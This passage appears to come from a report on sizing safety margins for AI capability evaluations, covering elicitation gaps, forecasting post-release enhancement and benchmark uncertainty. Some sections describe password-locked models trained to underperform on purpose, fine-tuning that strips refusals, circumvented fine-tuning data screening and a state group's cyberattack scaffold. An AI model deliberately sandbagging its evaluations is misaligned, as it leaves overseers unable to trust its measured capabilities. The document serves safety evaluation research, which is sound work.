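
The basic scaffold let the model run commands and Python code. The best scaffold added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. It also generated eight possible actions at every step, and METR trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among them.

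OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR's own work added only 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to dramatically improve a model that has been competently fine-tuned to act as an agent, though it still expected there was substantial room for improvement. However, a poor agent can easily make a model perform worse. Two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

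METR gave reasons its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks of a difficulty likely to show differences between these agents, and included some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved part of them. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the model without post-training, so the 5% was probably too low and the estimated gain from post-training too large.

It also gave reasons why they might be too low. The tasks didn't focus on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may have done less to improve those, which would leave more easy gains. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, without access to the weights, and METR left out obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations.

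The small final gain could mean that GPT-4 had little capability left to elicit, or that METR failed to elicit what remained. Tests on an ordinary model can't show which, because nobody knows the model's true capability.

### Models with a hidden capability

Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding a capability themselves. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do. The researchers then tried to recover that score without the password on tasks that involved writing code, solving math problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code.

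| Method | Recovery without the password |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Close to the full score, except for explaining errors in code |
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations from one subject | Usually as good on the other subjects as demonstrations from all of them |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's demonstrations | Partial, and often far below the full score |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers | Most of the score for writing code and explaining errors, but much less for math |

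A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the capability on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. When the demonstrations were poor, adding more didn't close the gap. Reinforcement learning worked poorly on math because the locked model initially produced almost no correct solutions to reward.

People testing for dangerous capabilities may not have good demonstrations, especially if a model is better at the task than any available expert. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that in some of its 2024 tests, Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. This resembles the weak-demonstration case, in which much of the capability stayed hidden.

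Password-locked models are also fairly easy to unlock. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that got it later through fine-tuning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that if almost any method can unlock a test model, the lock is weak, and unlocking it doesn't show that a method is strong. Researchers have since built models that are harder to unlock. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), they also trained the model's internal representations to change when the password was missing. Writing the beginning of the model's answer for it still recovered part of the capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* also recommends that developers check whether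 a low score comes from a model deliberately underperforming.

A developer can still check its elicitation procedure by locking a copy of its own model and giving it to its regular testers. If they recover only half of the known gap, the procedure is too weak. Recovering all of it doesn't show that the procedure is strong enough, because this test may be easier than real elicitation.

### Retests of the same model

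Some of the largest known shortfalls are in cybersecurity. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) collects cases in which later work far exceeded the original scores. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported success rates of 5% on one type of software vulnerability and 24% on another. Google's Project Naptime raised these to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises, five weeks of elicitation raised the success rate with GPT-4o from 40% to 92%.

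The computing budget can matter as much as the agent's design. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) gave six models much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit many answers. The two columns of gains below are averages in percentage points. They overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

| Benchmark | Usual and larger token budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
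|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

Repeated submissions help a model more if it finds out which answers are wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 when they didn't. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to a real user, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, and a real user wouldn't know which one to pick. Hackers can usually tell when they have broken into a computer, so they know whether to try again. Someone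 following a model's laboratory instructions may have to wait weeks to find out whether they worked.

AISI's results on hacking are more worrying, and a developer could use their units directly in the basic inequality. *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the frontier's time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. AISI defines the time horizon as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, rather than 50%. The increase is a factor of seven, or 2.8 doublings. By comparison, the invented shortfall in the first worked example was 0.3 doublings, and METR's trend on its own tasks predicts only 1.7 doublings of growth in six months.

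According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million would have missed capabilities that almost any attacker could afford to use.

Differences between competent scaffolds are often much smaller. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the two commercial agents did not outperform METR's own scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found differences of 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds with the same model, although one could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI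 found larger differences on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that scaffolds designed for one benchmark can do better than a general-purpose one.

Outside testers sometimes get lower scores from a model than its developer does. Epoch AI found that most developers' published scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, were close to its own. But for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic reported 65% on the hardest part of the test, while Epoch averaged 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the difference to evaluation settings. A regulator relying on Epoch's result would have needed an allowance just to reach the score Anthropic had already reported.

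The shortfall therefore depends a lot on the domain. It can be very large for hacking, where an agent works for a long time and can check whether it has succeeded. For exam questions with one short answer, a second tester often gets nearly the same result, though many attempts with feedback can still raise the score. An allowance based on the average would be too small for hacking and unnecessarily large for some other tests.

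### From retests to an allowance

To size the allowance, a developer could ask a second team to retest each model and record the gap

*d* = log₂(best later time horizon / original time horizon).

It would group the gaps by domain and by the effort of the second team, since a gap found after a week's work measures something different from one found after a month's. As with any known bias, the average gap becomes a correction, and the allowance covers only the excess over that average.

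Suppose a second team has spent a month on each of ten models and found gaps of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.6 doublings in hacking. (These numbers are invented.) The correction is the average, 0.45. Adding an allowance of 0.45 covers gaps up to 0.9, which is enough for nine of the ten models. Covering the tenth would take an allowance of 1.15. If the developer had mixed in gaps from easier domains, both the correction and the allowance would probably have been too small.

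Both teams have to test the same model on the same tasks. The second team should also use only techniques known on the day of the first test, because the enhancement allowance covers later inventions. That limit is awkward to enforce, so it is better to start the retest immediately than to wait a year.

Published comparisons are a poor substitute for planned retests, because a team that fails to beat the old score has little to publish. Petrov and Volkov chose their three large gaps as examples of underestimation, so a developer that treated them as typical would set its allowance far too high. The developer also needs to keep the results of retests that didn't beat the old score.

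Noise can also make the gap look too large. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) corrects for the tendency of the maximum of several noisy scores to be too high. If five agents all have a true success rate of 40%, and each measurement has a standard error of 4 points, the best of the five will score about 44.7% on average. The developer would see a gain of nearly 5 points even though no agent was better than the others. The developer can avoid this error by choosing the best agent on one set of runs and measuring it on fresh ones.

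Even a careful retest gives only a lower bound on the shortfall, because it measures the difference between two teams' results. If both teams overlook the same technique, the measured gap is zero. If the second team on InterCode-CTF had used an agent like the first team's, the 40% result would have looked reliable.

The developer can get some idea of the remaining shortfall by plotting the score against the budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, there is more to find. Scores were still rising at 50 million tokens for all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. A flat curve is more reassuring but can be misleading. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with less than 30 million tokens, so a tester who counted only complete attacks would have seen a flat line at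 zero up to that point. AISI partly avoids this problem by also counting progress through the attack's 32 steps. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve can also level off because of the test's design, for example if the agent manages its memory badly.

Retest results can also become outdated. AISI found that the time-horizon trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A developer that keeps testing with the smaller budget and bases its allowance on last year's models will underestimate the shortfall of its next model.

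### Testers who outmatch the attacker

It may be enough for a developer to know that no realistic attacker will get more out of a model than the developer's own testers did, without knowing everything the model could do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber such terrorists, and each is likely to be more skilled. If the contractors can't make the model dangerous, the terrorists probably can't either, and the shortfall allowance for this threat can be small.

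The testers have to be ahead of attackers in every respect that matters. AISI compares attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. Excellent programmers may still be a poor substitute for a trained microbiologist. Outside testers may also have less access than a thief would. For example, METR couldn't train GPT-4's weights directly in 2024, as someone who had stolen them could have.

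Computing resources are easy to underestimate because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose a model completes an attack in 0.2% of its runs, and each run costs $10. Testers who try five times have a 99% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who spends $10,000 can try 1,000 times and, if the runs are independent, has an 86% chance of at least one success. Testers who make only five runs would therefore not outmatch this attacker, even with a larger payroll.

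METR recommended in 2024 that testers give a model a computing budget of at least twice what a person would be paid for the same task. If an expert costs $100 an hour, a 20-hour task would justify $4,000 of computing, far more than AISI's most expensive run. Part of the shortfall may therefore be cheap to remove, and a developer should probably remove that part before reserving an allowance for it.

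No testing team can represent everyone who could work on a model once a company has published its weights. Redwood Research says a developer probably can't find testers who match the entire machine-learning research community. Retesting as methods improve helps only while the model stays on secure servers, where the developer can still respond. A foreign intelligence service may also have more specialists and computing power than the developer's testing team.

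Developers can hold contests to draw on some of the variety of methods that outsiders would try. Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research offered $7,500 in prizes for AI agents that could solve hacking challenges. In the first contest, four of the seven agents each solved 19 of 20 challenges. One of these had taken about 500 hours to design and another only 17. In a harder contest, the best agent solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Palisade's own best solved 5. Palisade said it hadn't designed its agent to connect to other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. The agents may not all have used the same underlying model, but that omission was still the kind of fixable defect that an in-house team can miss.

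A contest reaches only the people who choose to enter. Palisade invited nine startups that build hacking agents, and none accepted. But another startup entered without an invitation and supplied the best agent in both contests. A developer couldn't safely hold an open contest on biological weapons, because the winning entries might show people how to make such weapons.

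## Can enhancement after release be forecast?

Even a contest that attracted every willing expert could show only what people know how to do with a model today. The enhancement allowance has to cover what they learn to do with it later. A larger token budget counts as part of the elicitation shortfall if attackers could already afford it on the day of the test, and as enhancement if they can afford it only after prices fall.

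### What can still change

Goemans and colleagues divide later gains into three kinds: inference gain (more computing power when the model runs), systems gain (tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose) and asset gain (restricted data or equipment). Fine-tuning does change the weights, but only slightly and at little cost compared with the original training. Models that keep learning during use would make later gains even harder to separate from training, though most current models don't do this.

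The formal model behind this taxonomy is stated in words, without equations. It lists three ways testing and safeguards applied to an AI model can become less effective. The developer may fail to draw out capabilities that users later will (elicitation failure). It may find a dangerous capability but be unable to contain it (mitigation failure). Or the harm from missing a capability may rise (overhang cost). The enhancement allowance addresses elicitation failure. Overhang cost is a reason to enlarge the allowance as models improve, even if the expected gain stays the same, because an error of the same size then does more damage.

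Their evidence consists mostly of single cases. The small open model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as o3-mini (high), a larger OpenAI reasoning model, when it used a new way of combining many attempts at a problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Their example of systems gain is the elaborate scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in autumn 2025 for cyberattacks.

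Goemans and colleagues consider inference gain the most promising kind of enhancement to forecast, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between computing power and performance. In its hacking tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI also reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The budget doubled 4.3 times and the horizon 2.6 times, so each doubling of the budget produced about 0.6 doublings of the horizon. If that continued up to a billion tokens, the horizon would reach about 24 hours.

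A developer could combine such a curve with a forecast of what attackers will be able to spend. This extrapolation is risky because the curve may flatten anywhere beyond the last measurement. AISI is still developing methods to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. Systems gain is harder to extrapolate because it depends on inventions. For asset gain, even today's baseline is hard to establish.

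### Compute-equivalent gain

To size an allowance, a developer has to compare enhancements as different as a web browser and a better prompt. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, did this with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the benefit of an enhancement. The calculation has four steps:

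1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*.
2. Measure the score *q* of an equally trained model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model would need to score *q* without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

One of their examples concerns math problems. A model writes many solutions and a second model, the verifier, picks the best. Researchers improved the verifier by training it on people's judgments of each step, where earlier verifiers had learned only from whether the final answer was right. This raised the score from 52% to about 60%. With the old kind of verifier, a model that had about 200 times as much training compute scored 72%, so a 200-fold increase was worth 20 points. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 8 points are worth

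200^(8/20) ≈ 8.3.

The improved verifier therefore had a compute-equivalent gain of about 8, or three doublings. This figure depends heavily on how much the larger model improved. If 200 times the compute had added only 10 points, the same 8-point improvement would have given a gain of 200^(8/10), or about 69. A large gain may mean that the enhancement is very good, or just that extra training does little for that benchmark.

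Davidson and colleagues applied the method to published results for five types of enhancement. The table gives the range they found and the extra computing needed each time the model runs.

| Type | Smaller gains | Larger gains | Computing at use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, such as search | None (translation) | Over 43 (predicting encyclopedia text) | Up to 1.1× |
| Prompting | About 2 (some question answering) | Over 67 (a letter-joining puzzle) | Up to 50× |
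| Scaffolding | Too little data | Over 10 (coding) | About 80× |
| Choosing among several solutions | About 6 (coding) | Over 26 (math problems) | Up to 200× |
| Better fine-tuning data | None (many language tests) | Over 3,900 (following instructions) | No increase |

Most of the enhancements had gains above 5 on the tasks they suited, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 5 takes up 90% of a sixfold buffer, and a gain of 20 exceeds it.

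These figures are out of date, since any competent tester now uses most of the techniques. They are also biased upward, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results from the inventors of each technique, who tend to test it where it works best. Prompting a model to reason step by step produced a gain of about 9 on several early benchmarks, partly because the largest model in the comparison had too little training data for its size. Gains were much smaller in later data.

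### From single gains to a yearly rate

Setting an allowance requires a rate of improvement over time, which a list of separate gains doesn't provide. Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate such a rate for SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk assessment, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. With open and stolen models in mind, they asked how much a model released in one year would gain from the enhancements of the following years.

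They first reduced each gain to a value for an "average task". For example, a browser gave a gain of about 20 for answering questions but helped with only two of five kinds of task, so they counted it as 8. They then kept a running total for each type of enhancement. By October 2023 the totals were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools.

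Multiplying these five numbers would give a gain of about 860 million, which nobody believes. Enhancements partly do the same work, so the second adds less than it would alone. Lifland and colleagues therefore sorted the totals from largest to smallest, *c*₀ to *c*₄, and discounted each one more than the last:

total gain = *c*₀ × *c*₁^*M* × *c*₂^(*M*²) × *c*₃^(*M*³) × *c*₄^(*M*⁴).

They set *M* at 0.6, mostly by judgment. With their October 2023 totals, the formula gives a gain of about 45,000, whereas an *M* of 0.3 would give about 1,200. Davidson and colleagues also expected diminishing returns from combining enhancements but had too little data to estimate them, so almost no evidence supports the choice of *M*.

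The best-fitting line through the totals rose about tenfold a year. Lifland and colleagues warned that their work contained a lot of guesswork, and they mainly concluded that forecasting needs new experiments. Their estimate is still useful for comparison with Anthropic's informal figure of threefold a year. Enhancement would use up a sixfold buffer in about 20 months at the threefold rate and about nine months at the tenfold rate.

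The gains also arrived less evenly than a smooth yearly rate suggests. The total for prompting rose from 26 in May 2020 to 45 in January 2022, and the list has no later entries for it. The total for scaffolding rose from 2 to 7 in eight months, then to 44 over the next seven months, almost entirely because of one new agent design. Like the growth allowance, the enhancement allowance needs both an expected rate and a margin for a sudden jump.

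Reasoning models are the biggest such step since then. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve of benchmark score against training compute for OpenAI's ordinary models, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score. On graduate-level science questions, o1's improvement over GPT-4o was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 9. Across the benchmarks and models Epoch could compare, the estimated multiplier ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The extra training probably took less than 20% of the original compute.

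Epoch called these estimates highly uncertain. It had few models to compare and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and the largest gains were in fields such as math, where a computer can check the answer.

A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, more than Anthropic's old sixfold buffer. In a comparison of Claude models, Epoch found that reasoning training and longer thinking each contributed about half of those doublings, or a factor of roughly 3.2. Users of a hosted model may be able to make it think for longer, but only someone who can train the weights can add reasoning training. A company that published a capable model's weights in mid-2024, a few months before OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, would have needed a buffer large enough for both.

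### Scores of unchanged models

The most direct evidence would come from testing one model repeatedly over several years, each time with the best agents and tools then available. Hardly anyone has done this. Gundlach and colleagues compared 18 models under different scaffolds, but they state that they can't determine from their data how scaffolds have improved over time.

A few cases come close. The version of Qwen3-4B in the earlier example has the date July 2025 in its name, and the technique that brought it level with o3-mini (high) appeared about two months later, in September. OpenAI described the GPT-3 models in May 2020, and in October 2021 researchers showed that a 6-billion-parameter version with a verifier solved more math problems than the 175-billion-parameter version without one. Davidson and colleagues estimate that gain at more than 26-fold. Over 17 months, that is about tenfold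 a year, the same rate Lifland and colleagues found, but it covers only one subject and one well-chosen technique.

Other comparisons show how much an agent can matter without showing how fast agents improve. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, with two agents. One agent was a simple one that used only a command line, and the other was OpenAI's Codex. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives these success rates:

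| Model | Command-line agent | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 points |

The smallest model with the better agent did slightly better than the largest model with the simpler agent. An enhancement measured on one model may therefore have a much larger or smaller effect on another. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the same scaffold change improved some models and made others worse on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. In the strongest cases they examined, a better scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. An attacker could spend that saving on more attempts.

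Hosted models complicate such histories because a company can change a model's weights without changing its name. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and reported that the newer one completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Someone who had recorded only the model's name would have attributed the gain to better agents, when it came from further training.

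Published weights don't have this problem. A developer could pick several open models, keep the tasks private, and retest every model twice a year with the best current agents and fine-tuning methods. The rise in each model's score would measure enhancement directly. The tests would have to stop agents from finding the answers online, since gains from better search could otherwise be mistaken for better problem solving.

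### Measuring the ceiling before release

A developer can also try to make the enhancements itself, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI wanted to estimate the worst a determined attacker could do with it.

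They assumed an attacker with good technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but who couldn't train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system, which few attackers could match at the time. They compared the result with o3, a stronger OpenAI model available only as a hosted service, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

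The fine-tuned model did worse overall than o3 on OpenAI's internal tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. On outside biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3. It usually beat the other open models in biology, but only slightly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached "High" in either field.

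This is a better way to test an open model than measuring how often the released version refuses, because refusals are easy to remove. On one biology test, the released model scored zero only because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human experts. Little of that jump was an increase in capability, so a developer that treated it all as enhancement would set its allowance too high.

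Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison underestimates the worst-case capabilities of other open models, because they didn't fine-tune those models or give them the same tools. Correcting this would make gpt-oss look like a smaller advance over what was already available. It wouldn't change the comparison with o3, which matters more for the capability threshold.

The study's main limitation for setting an enhancement allowance is its date. It measured how much capability the best methods of mid-2025 could add, which is mostly elicitation shortfall. Fine-tuning captured some of the gains that later attackers would otherwise have made, but not all of them. OpenAI, or anyone else with enough computing power, could measure the remaining gains by repeating the exercise on the same weights with newer methods.

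### Three ways to release a model

How much of a future gain the allowance must cover depends on who can change the model and whether the developer can respond.

| | Hosted | Hosted with fine-tuning | Open or stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing at use | Users, within the developer's limits | Users, within the developer's limits | Anyone with enough chips |
| Tools and scaffolds | Users | Users | Anyone |
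| Further training | Developer only | Customers, with data the developer can screen | Anyone |
| Developer's response | Restrict or withdraw the model | Also reject data or close the service | None |
| Period to cover | Until the developer can retest and react | The same, with larger gains possible | No fixed end |

Davidson and colleagues suggest that monitoring could reduce the need for a buffer when a model is hosted. The company can see what customers send to the model and what it returns, and can cut off a dangerous use. Someone who builds a good scaffold around a hosted model still depends on the company to run the model.

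Offering fine-tuning lets customers do some of what an attacker could do with the weights. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out that companies usually screen the training data, but researchers have repeatedly got around the screening. They also found that Google was letting customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models without restrictions on the data. A company that offers fine-tuning should probably base its capability tests on a model that no longer refuses requests, since some customers will be able to produce one. It can at least close the service if a new fine-tuning method proves dangerous.

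With open or stolen weights, the attacker can use every method in the table without interference from the company, but still has to pay for computing. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that if companies get more of a model's performance from computing done when the model is used, securing the weights becomes somewhat less valuable, because an attacker then needs more than the weights. The cost of computing limits a lone criminal more than a government, and it limits both less each year if computing gets cheaper.

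### An allowance with no end date

If enhancement multiplies effective compute by *r* each year, an allowance for *y* years has to cover a factor of *r*^*y*. For a hosted model, *y* can be a fraction of a year, but for published weights it has no limit. After five years, the factor is 243 at the threefold rate and 100,000 at the tenfold rate. No company would consider a model that far below a threshold worth publishing.

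But gains on fixed weights probably won't continue at a constant rate. Davidson and colleagues thought that some enhancements, such as taking a majority vote among answers, might be available only once. If each year's gain, measured in doublings, were half the previous year's, the total gain would never exceed ninefold after a threefold first year, or a hundredfold after a tenfold first year. The allowance would then be finite, but still larger than Anthropic's old buffer. It was an open question whether such a ceiling exists when Davidson and colleagues wrote, and the score histories that could help answer it are missing.

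One could also argue that the allowance ends when the model becomes obsolete. Once someone else publishes a model better than the enhanced old one, attackers will use the new model and the old one adds little risk. Wallace and colleagues gave this kind of comparison more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company couldn't intervene after publication.

Comparing a release with existing models makes one company's safety margin depend on what its competitors publish. If ten open releases in a row each add 0.3 doublings to what was already available, together they multiply capability by eight. Each company could truthfully report little additional risk even as the combined increase passed the threshold. A company can therefore use the comparison to measure how much difference its own release makes, but not as a substitute for measuring the distance to the threshold.

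### Whether a buffer is the wrong instrument

Some researchers conclude that rules aimed at the model are becoming less useful. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that governments designed existing controls on computing power for training because they assumed that a model acquires its capability there. Davidson and colleagues had argued in 2023 that a regulator can hope to watch the few organizations that can pay to train a leading model, but that thousands can afford to improve one. Goemans and colleagues extend the argument to tests before release. If more of a system's capability comes from computing and scaffolds that other people supply, the developer's measurement covers less of the system that might do harm.

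Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. On this view, controlling models at or near the frontier still controls most of the danger, because Big Sleep and other impressive agents used such models. They reply that enhancements make dangerous capabilities available to more people even if they don't raise the maximum. The CAIS results fit both views. The smallest GPT-5.4 model with a good agent outperformed the largest with a simpler one, but the largest still came first when the models used the same agent.

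The additions that Goemans and colleagues propose include rules for companies that build powerful systems on other companies' models, and monitoring by cloud providers for signs of misuse. These would help most with hosted models and rented computers, but would do little about someone who runs an open model on their own machines. Goemans and colleagues also admit that monitoring cloud customers raises legal and privacy problems they haven't solved. They want such measures to supplement tests of the model.

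The argument against a buffer is therefore weakest for open weights, where enhancement is hardest to forecast. The developer of a hosted model can replace some of its buffer with monitoring and quick retests, but a developer that releases open weights can't reverse the release, so any buffer it wants has to be in place that day.

Asset gain is different because only a few governments and companies hold the relevant data or equipment. A developer can't estimate how much a classified collection of software flaws would add to its model, but a government that owns such a collection can test this. Until one does, the developer should list asset gain as unmeasured rather than give it an allowance of zero.

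## Benchmark noise and the uncertainty budget used in metrology

In metrology, the science of measurement, the standard format for listing sources of error is the uncertainty budget. This is a table of every source of uncertainty, including those nobody can measure well, with the size of each and its contribution to the total. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide by a joint committee of international standards and scientific bodies, sets out the rules for drawing one up. Metrologists usually call it the GUM, short for Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement. An AI developer that wants separate allowances could copy the format, which suits the allowance for benchmark noise best.

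### How a budget works

Piano (2026), in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*, explains the method, which comes down to six steps:

1. Define the measurand, the quantity that the measurement should determine.
2. Write a measurement model, *Y* = *f*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ), for calculating the measurand from a set of inputs.
3. Correct for any known bias.
4. Give each input a standard uncertainty, *u*, which is the standard deviation of its possible error. A Type A evaluation uses the scatter of repeated measurements. A Type B evaluation uses other knowledge, such as a manufacturer's specifications or an expert's judgment.
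5. Combine the standard uncertainties into a single figure, *u*꜀.
6. Multiply *u*꜀ by a coverage factor, *k*, to get a margin with a stated level of confidence. Engineers often use *k* = 2, which covers about 95% of cases.

The formula for the fifth step is

*u*꜀² = Σ *c*ᵢ²*u*ᵢ² + 2 Σ *c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ cov(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ),

where the second sum counts each pair of inputs once. The sensitivity coefficient, *c*ᵢ = ∂*f*/∂*X*ᵢ, is the amount by which the result changes when input *i* changes by one unit. The covariances allow for errors that move together, as when a warm workshop affects several readings at once. If the errors are independent, the second sum is zero and the formula becomes the root of the sum of squares that structural engineers use for partial factors.

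In one of Piano's examples, the calibration of an instrument accounts for 68% of the variance in a length measurement, repeatability for 30% and the fineness of the scale for 2%. Buying an instrument with a finer scale would therefore waste money. An AI developer could use an uncertainty budget in the same way, to decide whether to pay for more tasks, more runs or better grading.

### Fifty tasks

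Suppose a model passes 10 out of 50 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* tasks is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.2 × 0.8/50) = 0.057,

or 5.7 percentage points. The developer only needs protection against a true success rate that is higher than the measured one, so it can use a one-sided limit. For 95% confidence, *k* is 1.645 and the allowance is 9.3 points. The upper limit on the model's success rate is then 29.3%.

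*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error and the number of questions with every score, which helps readers avoid mistaking noise for a real difference. For example, Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hardest part of GPQA, and Epoch AI measured 84.8% with a standard error of 2.6 points, so the two results are consistent.

The formula is only approximate when there are few successes. A more careful method, the Wilson interval, gives an allowance of 10.7 points instead of 9.3. With no successes, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong because a model with a true success rate of 5.8% would still fail all 50 tasks about one time in twenty. The allowance should therefore be about 5.8 points. Tests for dangerous capabilities often produce scores near zero, at least at first, so a developer that used the simple formula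 would have little or no noise allowance when it most wanted to show that a model was safe.

Related tasks are a bigger problem. If five tasks all involve breaking into the same kind of server, a model that can do one can probably do the others, so the five results contain less information than five independent ones. If each family has *g* tasks whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance rises by a factor of about 1 + (*g* − 1)ρ. The table applies this formula to 50 tasks in ten families of five.

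| Correlation within a family | Standard error | One-sided 95% allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 points | 9.3 points |
| 0.2 | 7.6 points | 12.5 points |
| 0.5 | 9.8 points | 16.1 points |
| 1 | 12.6 points | 20.8 points |

In the last row, the 50 tasks give no more information than ten independent tasks would. Miller measured this effect with Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. Allowing for related questions made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, where many questions concern the same passage of text. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each math problem into several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. A developer that ignored the grouping on a test like DROP would set its allowance at about a third of the proper size.

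### What more runs can and can't fix

The 5.7 points come from two sources. The developer happened to choose these 50 tasks and not others, and the model might do better or worse on a second attempt at the same task. Miller separates the two. With *K* runs of each task, the variance of the average score is

(variance between tasks + variance between runs/*K*)/*n*.

If the two variances are equal, running each task four times reduces the standard error from 5.7 points to 4.5. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to 4.0, and reducing it further would require new tasks.

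Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At zero temperature, it will always get the first right and the second wrong. This removes the variation between runs but increases the variation between questions, which triples in one of Miller's examples.

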